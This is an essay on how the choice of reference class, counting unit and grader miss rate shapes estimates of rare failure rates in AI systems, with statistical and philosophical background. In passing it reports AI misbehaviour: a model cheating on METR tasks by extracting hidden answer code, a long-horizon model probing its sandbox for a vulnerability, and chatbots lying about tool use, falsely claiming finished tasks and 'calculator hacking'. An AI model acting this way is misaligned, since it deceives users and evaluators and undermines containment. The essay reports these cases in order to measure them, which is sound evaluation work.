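# Choosing the reference class when estimating rare failure rates from tests

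## Failure rates and the cases they are counted over

A failure rate is the number of times a system fails divided by the number of cases in which it could have failed. Engineers quote failure rates for brakes, surgeons for operations, and AI developers for chatbot failures such as deceiving a user about which tools the chatbot used. Someone has to decide which cases belong in the denominator, although most of the argument is about the numerator, meaning what went wrong and how badly. When failures are rare, the choice of cases can change the rate by a factor of ten or a hundred without any change in the system.

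The reference class of a rate is the set of cases counted in its denominator. Any case belongs to many such classes. For example, a chatbot request may be in English, be about medicine and have a forty-page attachment. The class of requests with each feature has its own failure rate, and choosing which class to use is an old problem in philosophy and statistics.

For a system in service, one natural reference class is all the inputs its users send it. The deployment distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Software engineers call this the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses it to define failure probability as the chance that the system gets an input wrong when the input is drawn at random from the operational profile.

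The test distribution is the mix of cases from which evaluators draw their tests, and it can differ considerably from the mix that occurs in deployment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as desired in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The company had picked those conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The 8% failure rate therefore applies only to unusually hard conversations of this kind.

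The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined, since a broader definition puts more cases in the numerator. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long people need for the task. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but this also changed the reference class, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust.

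### An overall rate is a weighted sum

Suppose the cases in a class fall into several kinds, or strata, and each stratum has its own failure rate. The rate for the whole class is then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of cases in stratum i, pᵢ is the failure rate within that stratum, and the shares add up to one. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with systems built from several language models, takes the shares from a log of use or from a declared profile. It draws the strata along features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task, so that the cases within one stratum are about equally hard.

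A hypothetical assistant handles 10 million requests a month. Ordinary requests make up 99% of them and fail once in a million. The other 1% are long tasks in which the assistant uses tools over many steps. These fail once in a thousand.

| Cases counted | Requests a month | Expected failures a month | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 9,900,000 | 9.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Long tool-using tasks | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
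| All requests | 10,000,000 | 109.9 | about 1.1 in 100,000 |

The formula gives the bottom row as 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001099. Counting only ordinary requests gives a rate 11 times lower, and counting only long tasks gives one about 91 times higher.

All three rates are correct. The operator needs the overall rate to estimate how many incidents to expect next month (about 110). A customer about to hand over a long task should use the 1 in 1,000 rate, since the overall rate would badly mislead them. A firm that plans to block all tool use can reasonably quote 1 in 1,000,000. Errors arise when someone uses a rate computed for one of these questions to answer another.

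The example also shows that a small share of the traffic can account for most of the failures. Long tasks are 1% of requests and produce 91% of the failures. If their share grew to 2%, the overall rate would nearly double, to about 2.1 in 100,000, even though the assistant had not become worse at any task. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites a real case of the same effect, in which OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. It would answer about 87% correctly for users who sent nine easier questions for every harder one, and about 59% if the proportions were reversed. The task mixes in the cited evaluation were illustrative rather than measured. This is a common weakness of such calculations, which take the pᵢ from tests but rely on guesses for the wᵢ.

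The gap between the two strata is an assumption here, but long tasks do introduce distinct problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work on its own for long periods, that spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox. Earlier models had stopped trying. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour, and the company concluded that evaluations should match real use in task length as well as task mix.

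### What a test without failures shows

Tests for rare failures often find none. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that two thousand runs per model typically produce no failures. A test with no failures gives an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

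The usual shortcut is the rule of three: if n cases produce no failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. It takes two lines to derive. If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all n cases succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which a clean test would be a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n

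*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind back to 1934. The simple form comes from a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) recommended it to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero. Eypasch collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of patients in the series.

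Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, treat the upper bound as a maximum risk and propose 2/(5n) as the best estimate when n cases have produced no event. For a hospital with no preventable sepsis deaths among 50 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.8%. The estimate is better suited to comparing two treatments, and the bound to claiming that a system's failure rate is no higher than a given level.

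Neither number can make up for a small test. Suppose evaluators try 3,000 requests, drawn at random from the invented assistant's traffic. The test will contain about 30 long tasks and will come out clean some 97% of the time. The upper bound is then 1 in 1,000, about 91 times the true rate, and even the formula of Quigley and colleagues overshoots twelvefold. To push the bound down to the true 1.1 in 100,000, the evaluators would need roughly 273,000 requests without a failure, and an assistant with exactly that failure rate would get through such a test only one time in twenty. The same limit appears at the scale of a large company: OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) concedes that a failure which occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a run of a million. (The chance is a little under 10%.)

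An upper bound on a failure rate holds only if the test cases come from the class that the claim is about. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that no harmful answers to 520 test prompts gives an upper bound of about 1 in 174, but this bound applies only to prompts like those 520. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test distribution to the deployment distribution, a test with no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures may all come from kinds of prompts that are rare in the test but very common in use.

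If evaluators test the invented assistant on a million ordinary requests and no long tasks, they have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, their upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in a million. That bound is sound for ordinary requests, but the true rate over all requests is 11 in a million. More testing of the same kind would only tighten the bound for ordinary requests. A claim about the whole service would need a separate argument about the cases left out.

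The derivation also treats the test cases as independent. Test authors often create families of prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ measures how closely the results within a family agree. With families of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The bound loosens from 1 in 174 to about 1 in 50. Kaur calls the substitution a first-order heuristic, but agreement within families certainly loosens the bound.

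### The unit of counting

A denominator also has a unit. Chatbot failures can be counted per turn (one user message with the reply to it), per conversation or per user, and the same events give a different rate each time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the research paper behind OpenAI's simulations, state their results per 100,000 turns. Suppose a model fails in 1 turn in 100,000 and a conversation lasts 20 turns. If turns fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in the conversation is

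1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000. Someone who has 50 such conversations in a year faces a risk of about 1 in 100.

Independence matters here as well. If failures cluster, so that a conversation that goes wrong contains four bad turns on average, the same rate per turn means only 1 bad conversation in 20,000. Applying a rate per turn from short conversations to long ones can cause the opposite error. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange grows. In that case, the twentieth turn is riskier than the first, and multiplying the early rate by 20 gives too low a figure.

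A rate can differ severalfold depending on the unit it is counted over. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. (These are signs in the users and not failures of the model, but the arithmetic is the same.) Kaur found a harder case in the document that Anthropic published with its model Claude 2. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts, or 1.2%, had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate over the 1,640 responses because the document does not give the number of harmful ones.

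Changing the unit can also shrink the difference between strata. If each long task of the invented assistant consists of 200 steps, and a failed task contains one failed step, then long tasks fail once in 200,000 steps. They are then five times as risky per step as ordinary single-step requests, although they were a thousand times as risky per request. A customer who wants the task done will care about the failure rate per task, while an engineer looking for the faulty component may well prefer the rate per step.

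### How often a system fails, and how often an evaluation misses it

So far we have assumed that every recorded success is real. In practice, a person or another AI model has to judge each output, and that judge misses some failures. The miss rate is the share of real failures that an evaluation does not find. (Some evaluators instead measure the share of faulty systems that pass.) The complementary term in medicine is sensitivity, which the University of Nottingham, in teaching material on diagnosis, defines as the proportion of people with a disease who test positive. The miss rate is one minus the sensitivity.

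A failure rate is the share of all cases that fail, while a miss rate is the share of those failures that the grader, the person or program that judges the outputs, overlooks. If the grader overlooks 40% of the invented assistant's 110 failures in a month, it finds 66, and the operator records a failure rate of 0.66 in 100,000 instead of the true 1.1. The assistant is very reliable and the grader is rather poor, but neither fact can be inferred from the other.

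*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises that when a trial reports no harm, reviewers ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate, accounts for the number of patients but assumes perfect detection. If the grader misses a share m of failures, a case produces a recorded failure with probability p(1 − m), where p is the true failure rate. The upper bound then becomes 3/(n(1 − m)), which grows without limit as m approaches one. At a miss rate of 40%, the bound is 5/n.

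Finding m is difficult because it requires knowing which failures were real by some means other than the evaluation itself. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, use the example of a liver scan whose results doctors could compare with the diagnosis from surgery, biopsy or a post-mortem. An AI developer with ten million conversations has no such independent check on most of them. Graders also raise false alarms, which can outnumber the real failures they detect when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand would add about 10,000 false alarms to the assistant's 66 detected failures.

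The miss rate has its own reference class, the set of all failures, so it weights cases differently from the failure rate. Suppose the grader catches every failure among ordinary requests and half of those in long tasks. Long tasks are 1% of the traffic but produce 91% of the failures, so the grader misses 50 of the 110 failures, or 45%. Evaluators who checked the grader only on ordinary requests would have estimated its miss rate at zero.

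Even a perfect grader can judge only the cases it is given. Williams and colleagues argue that when test cases are sampled from real traffic, coverage (whether a test includes the kinds of case in which failures occur) becomes largely a matter of running enough cases and auditing them sensitively enough to spot the failures. This holds only while the sample resembles the traffic. If the evaluators of the invented assistant leave out long tasks, they will miss at least 91% of the failures that users will meet, however carefully they read the rest.

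## The reference class problem in philosophy and statistics

The logician John Venn described the reference class problem in 1866, and his main example was life insurance. An insurer can't know whether a man called John Smith will die within a year, so it asks what share of men like him do. But Smith is a man of thirty, an Englishman, a resident of India and a person with tuberculosis, and each of these classes has its own death rate. Venn pointed out that every person or event has countless attributes and so belongs to countless classes, and that logic alone gives no reason to pick one of them.

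The reference class problem arises whenever someone applies a rate to a single case. A customer about to give the invented assistant a long medical task could use the failure rate for long tasks, for medical requests or for all requests.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Venn advised choosing a class whose members resemble Smith in as many ways as possible, provided that it is large enough to give stable figures. The death rate of all animals would be useless to the insurer. Ideally, the insurer would use the death rate of consumptive thirty-year-olds in Smith's trade and town, but that class may have only three members. The insurer therefore drops one attribute after another until the extra cases no longer make up for the loss of resemblance.

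The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this into a rule in 1949. Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, quotes it: use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For a 21-year-old with tuberculosis, that is the class of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. Attributes that make no difference to the rate, such as a patient's initials, can be ignored. In symbols, an attribute C is irrelevant to an outcome A within a class K if

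P(A | K and C) = P(A | K)

where the bar means "given". Reichenbach accepted that the rule makes a single person's probability depend on what we know. The death rate of 21-year-olds is a fact about the world, and it stays the same when a doctor discovers that one of them has tuberculosis. What changes is the class that the doctor should use for that patient. Reichenbach regarded talk of one patient's probability as shorthand for a statement about a class.

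The rule depends heavily on the word "reliable", because without it the narrowest class contains a single case. Fetzer illustrates this with his own car, a 1970 Audi with a Kentucky licence plate and 88,358.4 miles on the odometer, which failed to start on a misty morning in March 1976, half an hour after he had drunk a cup of coffee. No other event fits the full description. A class of one has a failure rate of either 0% or 100%, and it can't show whether the damp or the coffee mattered. To find out, Fetzer would have to compare damp mornings with dry ones across many cars, which requires wider classes.

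### When two classes overlap

Reichenbach's rule works best when the classes are nested, like men, Englishmen and Englishmen of thirty. Venn also considered classes that merely overlap. Suppose that nine in ten English people who move to Madeira are harmed by the climate, while nine in ten consumptives benefit from it. Both statistics apply to Smith, a consumptive Englishman, but they support opposite predictions about how the climate would affect him, and neither class is narrower than the other.

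Reichenbach would use the class of consumptive English people. If nobody has counted them, his rule gives no answer, and the only option is to collect more data. We can infer little about the overlap from the two known rates. Suppose 500,000 of the assistant's 10 million monthly requests are about medicine and 5 of these fail, a rate of 1 in 100,000. Long tasks fail once in 1,000. Only 1,000 requests are both long and medical, and the operator has no separate count of their failures. They might account for none of the five medical failures or all of them, so their failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 200 and need not lie between the two known rates.

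Counts can occasionally resolve a reference class problem. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) repeat a well-known puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts and two of the three Canadians paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, and the puzzle is whether the probability that he didn't pay is 99% (as a spectator), 10% (as a scout) or 33% (as a Canadian). None of these is right, because the counts imply that he paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers if nobody were counted twice, but only 10 people paid, so one payer must belong to both groups, and Alfred is the only person who does.

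When the counts don't settle which class to use, people usually rely on what they know about causes. Venn thought the state of Smith's lungs probably matters more to his health than his birthplace, so he favoured the figures for consumptives. Similarly, an engineer who knew that the assistant's failures came from tool use, whatever the subject, would apply the rate for long tasks to long medical ones. This may be sensible, but it depends on evidence other than the two rates.

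An insurer with many clients is better placed than Smith. It could put consumptive English clients in either table and still balance its books in the long run, as long as the mix of clients stayed the same. Venn doubted that the mix would stay the same, because once these clients noticed that consumptives paid lower premiums, they would all register as consumptives, and the death rates in both groups would change.

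### The broadest class that no relevant factor divides

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest homogeneous class, meaning the largest class that no relevant factor divides into parts with different rates. One starts with a wide class and splits it by every factor that changes the rate, but no others, because splitting by irrelevant factors needlessly discards data.

Roth and Tolbert recount an incident that shows why relevance matters. The historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of a Washington club, was walking through it when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so she had apparently used race as her reference class. But all the attendants wore uniforms. Once she had seen that Franklin wasn't wearing one, his race was no further evidence of whether he worked there.

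Salmon's condition covers every possible way of dividing the class, and Roth and Tolbert note that no finite amount of data or computation can confirm that a class meets it. Violations are also hard to detect when failures are rare. If 10,000 test cases contain no failures, any way of dividing them gives a failure rate of zero in both parts, so the class will look perfectly homogeneous even if one kind of case is a thousand times as likely to fail as the rest. In the Madeira example, the condition correctly rules out both the English and the consumptives as too mixed, but it gives no estimate for Smith.

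### Other theories of probability

Venn and Reichenbach were frequentists, who hold that a probability is a frequency within a class. Many philosophers have seen the reference class problem as a fatal objection to this view. Fetzer concluded that Karl Popper's theory, in which probabilities are physical tendencies called propensities, should replace Reichenbach's. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that switching theories doesn't help, because versions of all the main rival theories have the same problem.

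The classical theory defines a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. Someone has to decide which cases are equally possible. A ball of unknown colour has a 1/2 probability of being red if the cases are "red" and "not red", but 1/3 if they are red, blue and green.

In the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a statement. Smith's nationality supports one forecast about Madeira and his illness supports another, so choosing a reference class means choosing which evidence to use. Using all the evidence avoids that choice, but the degree of support still depends on the language that describes the evidence and on the rule for learning from it. Rudolf Carnap, who worked out the theory in most detail, found a continuum of possible rules.

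A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. One run of the assistant is an instance of several types of set-up, such as "this model answering a request" and "this model using tools for an hour", and each type may have its own tendency. Some propensity theorists avoid choosing among these types by treating the entire state of the world as the set-up, but that state never recurs, so nobody can measure its tendency by repeating it.

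Subjectivists treat probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) discusses a proposal that doctors should understand a patient's risk this way. If all a doctor knows is that 3% of some population have a heart attack within ten years, 3% is a reasonable credence for any member of it. But the patient may also be a smoker, a diabetic or an athlete, and the doctor then has several rates to reconcile. A subjectivist can refuse to reconcile them and require only that a person's credences be coherent. Devanesan points out that this would allow someone to be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided they were 1% sure that it won't.

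Hájek calls the versions that avoid the problem "no-theory" theories because they do not make clear why probability should guide action. The versions that give real guidance must specify which evidence or class to use, so they face the problem again.

### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Hájek divides the reference class problem into two problems. The metaphysical problem is what an event's probability could be, if it changes with how we classify the event. The epistemological problem is which of the resulting probabilities a person should rely on.

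His answer to the metaphysical problem is to treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually define it in terms of unconditional probabilities:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek starts from the conditional probability P(A | B). On this view, a question about the probability of A is incomplete without a condition B, just as a question about the distance to Paris is incomplete without a starting point. Smith has one probability of benefiting from Madeira given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and the two don't conflict.

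This does remove the apparent contradiction. It also helps in practice by showing that "the assistant fails once in a million requests" is incomplete until its condition is stated. Little of the problem remains when the question supplies the condition, as when an operator asks how many failures to expect next month.

A customer with a single long medical task gets much less help. They know that P(failure | long) is 1 in 1,000 and P(failure | medical) is 1 in 100,000, but they need P(failure | long and medical), for which there are no data. Conditioning on everything they know about the task would leave a class of one, as with Fetzer's car. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains.

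Devanesan describes a similar case in medicine, where a doctor knows the effect of each of two drugs a patient takes but not how they interact. The effects might add up, cancel out or cause harm. Devanesan concludes that without evidence about the interaction, no credence would be rational for the doctor. This seems too strong, because the doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe the second drug, and usually knows something about how similar drugs combine. But that knowledge is evidence about interactions, and the doctor could not have got it from the effect of each drug alone.

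### Bias and variance

Statisticians treat the choice of class as a trade between two kinds of error. Bias is the error from using a class whose true rate differs from the one we want, and more data from the same class won't reduce it. Variance measures how much an estimate would scatter from one sample to the next, and it falls as the number of cases grows. The expected squared error of an estimate is

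bias² + variance

For a rare failure with true rate p, the variance of a rate estimated from n independent cases is about p/n. Narrowing the class usually reduces the bias, but it also reduces n.

Suppose that long medical tasks fail at 2 in 1,000, and that evaluators know the rate for all long tasks, 1 in 1,000, precisely. If they use the broader rate, the bias is 0.001 and the squared error is 0.000001. If they use only the results of n tests of long medical tasks, the bias is zero and the variance is about 0.002/n. The expected squared errors are equal when n is about 2,000. With fewer tests, the broader rate has the smaller expected squared error, even though it is wrong by a factor of two. If long medical tasks failed at 5 in 1,000, the narrower class would do better after only about 310 tests.

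Squared error penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally. People who use failure rates to decide whether something is safe may reasonably consider underestimates worse, and in this example the broader rate is always an underestimate.

How much data makes a class's statistics "reliable", in Reichenbach's sense, depends mainly on the number of failures. If a test is expected to produce k failures, the actual number will typically vary by about √k, so the relative error is about 1/√k. A 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 times as far on each side. To pin the rate down to within 50%, evaluators therefore need

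1.96/√k = 0.5, so k ≈ 15

When 15 failures are observed, the exact interval for the expected number is lopsided, running from about 8.4 to 24.7. Observing 15 failures takes about 15,000 cases if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 15 million if it is 1 in a million.

The invented assistant handles 15,000 long tasks in less than five days. Its ordinary requests, which fail once in a million, would take about a month and a half to produce 15 failures. Long medical tasks arrive at only 1,000 a month, so even if they failed as often as 1 in 1,000, 15 failures would take 15 months. Ten yes-or-no features divide requests into 1,024 classes. Even if every class failed as often as 1 in 1,000, measuring them all would take 15,000 cases each, or over 15 million in total.

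### Partial pooling

Evaluators don't have to choose between the narrow rate and the broad one. Partial pooling combines them, and gives the narrow class more weight as its data accumulate:

pooled rate = (n × narrow rate + m × broad rate) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of cases tested in the narrow class, and m is the weight given to the broad rate, measured in cases. Suppose m is 2,000 and the broad rate is the 1 in 1,000 rate for all long tasks.

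| Long medical tasks tested | Failures | Narrow rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 400 | 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 600 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 216 |

With 400 tests, the estimate stays close to the broad rate, so it doesn't fall to zero if there are no failures or rise to 1 in 200 if there are two. With 20,000 tests, the broad rate has little effect on the estimate.

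The value of m should reflect how much failure rates differ between similar classes. For rare failures, it is roughly the average rate divided by the variance of the true rates across those classes. An m of 2,000 is appropriate if kinds of long task fail at 1 in 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 in 1,000. If their rates were closer together, m would be larger and the estimates would move further towards the broad rate. Evaluators usually have to estimate this variation from the same few failures, so m is uncertain.

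Pooling also assumes that, before seeing the results, the evaluators had no reason to think the narrow class was special. Pooling reduces the average error over many classes, but partly by making unusually dangerous classes look more ordinary. If long medical tasks fail once in 200, the estimate of 1 in 600 is three times too low.

### Choosing a class by model selection

The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts choose between reference classes with the methods statisticians use to choose between models. One of his examples is the case of Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler who had made seven earlier trips. To estimate how much he had carried on those trips, prosecutors used the loads of other Nigerian couriers caught at the same New York airport. They could also have used couriers of all nationalities, or couriers at other airports. Cheng argues that deciding whether nationality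 should define the class is much like deciding whether to include it as a variable in a regression.

A common method is the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of rates that the model estimates and L is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting rates. A lower value is better. Splitting a class always fits the data at least as well, but each extra rate adds 2 to the score.

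Suppose evaluators have tested 10,000 long tasks and seen 10 failures, and that 400 of the tasks were medical and produced 2 of the failures. Splitting medical tasks from the rest increases ln L by

2 ln(0.005/0.001) + 8 ln(0.000833/0.001) ≈ 1.76

Giving long medical tasks their own rate improves the fit, which lowers the AIC by 3.5, but the extra rate raises it by 2. The AIC is lower overall, so the evaluators split the class and estimate a rate of 1 in 200 for long medical tasks. If only one of the ten failures had been medical, the better fit would have lowered the AIC by just 0.7, and the evaluators would have kept a single class with a rate of 1 in 1,000. One failure can therefore change the estimate for these tasks fivefold, which is a good reason to prefer partial pooling when failures are this scarce.

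The result also depends on the criterion. The Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative, adds a penalty of ln n for each extra rate, or about 9.2 here, and would reject the split even with two medical failures. These methods can also compare only the classes that someone has proposed. In a trial, the two sides usually propose them, but evaluators of an AI system have to draw up their own list. If that list omits the division that separates out the dangerous cases, no criterion will reveal the omission.

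### Many predictions made together

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions instead of one. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will need readmission and sends nurses to visit those at highest risk. Two models might be equally accurate overall and still give many patients very different risks. The hospital would then seem to have no good reason for visiting one set of patients rather than the other.

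A single patient's outcome can't settle the disagreement. If one model gives Alice a 30% risk and the other gives her 20%, both figures are compatible with her being readmitted and with her staying at home. But if the models' estimates differ for a thousand patients, those patients form a reference class, and the hospital can count how many of them return. Roth and Tolbert's Reconcile procedure relies on this, and uses a tolerance ε, such as 0.05.

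1. Find all the cases on which the two models' predictions differ by more than ε.
2. Separate the cases in which the first model gives the higher prediction from those in which the second does, and take the larger group.
3. Compare the observed rate in that group with each model's average prediction. The two averages are more than ε apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than ε/2.
4. Correct that model's predictions for the group so that their average matches the observed rate.
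5. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε on no more than a share ε of all cases.

For example, suppose the models predict average risks of 30% and 20% for a group of 1,000 patients, and 280 of them return. The second model was 8 percentage points too low, and the hospital raises its predictions for the group by that amount. Each correction reduces the model's average squared error by an amount of the order of ε³. Since that error can't fall below zero, the procedure must end. For two models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert calculate that agreement to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, at 95% confidence, takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases. (The calculation ignores constant factors.)

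The amount of data Reconcile needs doesn't depend on how many features describe each patient, because it checks only the groups on which the models disagree. Measuring every combination of ten yes-or-no features would require data for 1,024 classes.

Alice's probability is still unsettled. She may be among the 5% of patients for whom the models still give different predictions. Even if both models give her the same probability, the hospital has checked their predictions only as averages over large groups, and another pair of models might both have given her a different one.

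The method works much less well for rare failures, because ε is an absolute difference. Suppose one model predicts that each of the assistant's requests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and another predicts 1 in a million. With ε at 0.05, these count as the same prediction. The tolerance also applies to the share of cases in which the predictions can differ by more than ε. Long medical tasks make up 1 in 10,000 of the assistant's requests, so the two models' predictions for them could be completely different and still fall within the tolerance.

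A smaller tolerance requires far more data. In Roth and Tolbert's tightest bound, the number of cases grows as √E/ε^3.5, where E is the initial squared error. For failures that occur about once in 1,000, E is about 0.001. Setting ε to 0.001 as well gives roughly 3 billion cases, again ignoring constants, compared with 15,000 to measure the rate of a single class. For failures that occur once in a million, the same calculation gives about 3 × 10¹⁸. These figures are enough to guarantee agreement between any two models, and a particular pair may need far fewer. But even 3 billion cases would leave long medical tasks unchecked, because their share of the traffic is below the tolerance. The operator could run the procedure on long tasks alone, of which medical ones make up 1%, but would first have to decide to divide the tasks by length.

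## Counting over the cases expected in use

The main argument for testing on the cases expected in use is that an operator needs the failure rate over the deployment distribution to forecast how many failures will occur. A random sample of real traffic also contains every kind of case roughly in proportion to its share, including important kinds that evaluators might overlook if they divided the cases into classes themselves. After release, the developer can check the forecast by repeating the measurement on live traffic.

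### The operational profile

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, turned this idea into a procedure for software testers in a 1993 article on operational profiles. Testers list the operations that users perform, estimate each operation's share of total use, and test the operations in those proportions. Musa recommended building the list from the top down. Testers start with types of customer, split each into types of user, and work through the system's modes and functions to individual operations, multiplying the shares at each step.

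Suppose that law firms send 4% of the invented assistant's requests, that paralegals send half of those, and that one in ten of the paralegals' requests is a contract review. The share of these reviews is then

0.04 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.002

or 0.2% of all requests, so a test of 3,000 requests should include six of them.

Testing in proportion to use also tends to find the faults that cause the most failures first. If the assistant has one fault that spoils 1 in 10,000 requests and another that spoils 1 in a million, a random test of 20,000 requests has an 86% chance of hitting the first and a 2% chance of hitting the second. At 10 million requests a month, the first fault causes 1,000 failures and the second causes 10, so the test will probably lead engineers to the more useful repair.

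This treats all failures as equally bad. If the rarer fault could kill someone, the engineers would also have to consider the cost of each failure:

expected cost per case = Σ wᵢpᵢcᵢ

This is the weighted sum for the overall failure rate, with each term multiplied by cᵢ, the average loss from a failure in stratum i. The shares still come from the deployment distribution.

Estimating the shares is often the hardest part. Testers can take them from the logs of an earlier version, but for a new product they have to rely on market research or guesswork. Listing the operations of a chatbot is also hard, because users can type anything. A developer with logs can skip the list by sampling past conversations at random.

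### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, works this way. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
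3. Use an automated auditor to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the graders (also AI models), and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involved disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model hadn't.

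In each simulated case, the new model writes only the last reply, and everything before it comes from a conversation with an older model. The simulation therefore can't show how the new model would have steered the conversation, or how users would have adapted to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

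### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model will want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of hard prompts taken from real use that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three changes of model, giving 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

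Extremist content accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. The test recorded a rate of zero for all four models, so it showed no change between releases. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. These rates rest on very few cases, since 2.0 per 100,000 is four replies in a sample of 200,000. Prompts that had drawn failures from earlier models apparently did not cover the situations in which later models produced extremist content.

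The simulation also estimates the rate itself, whereas a score on hard prompts has to be converted into one using data from past releases. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some of the results for GPT-5.4 show how much the errors varied:

| Behaviour (rates per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
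|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

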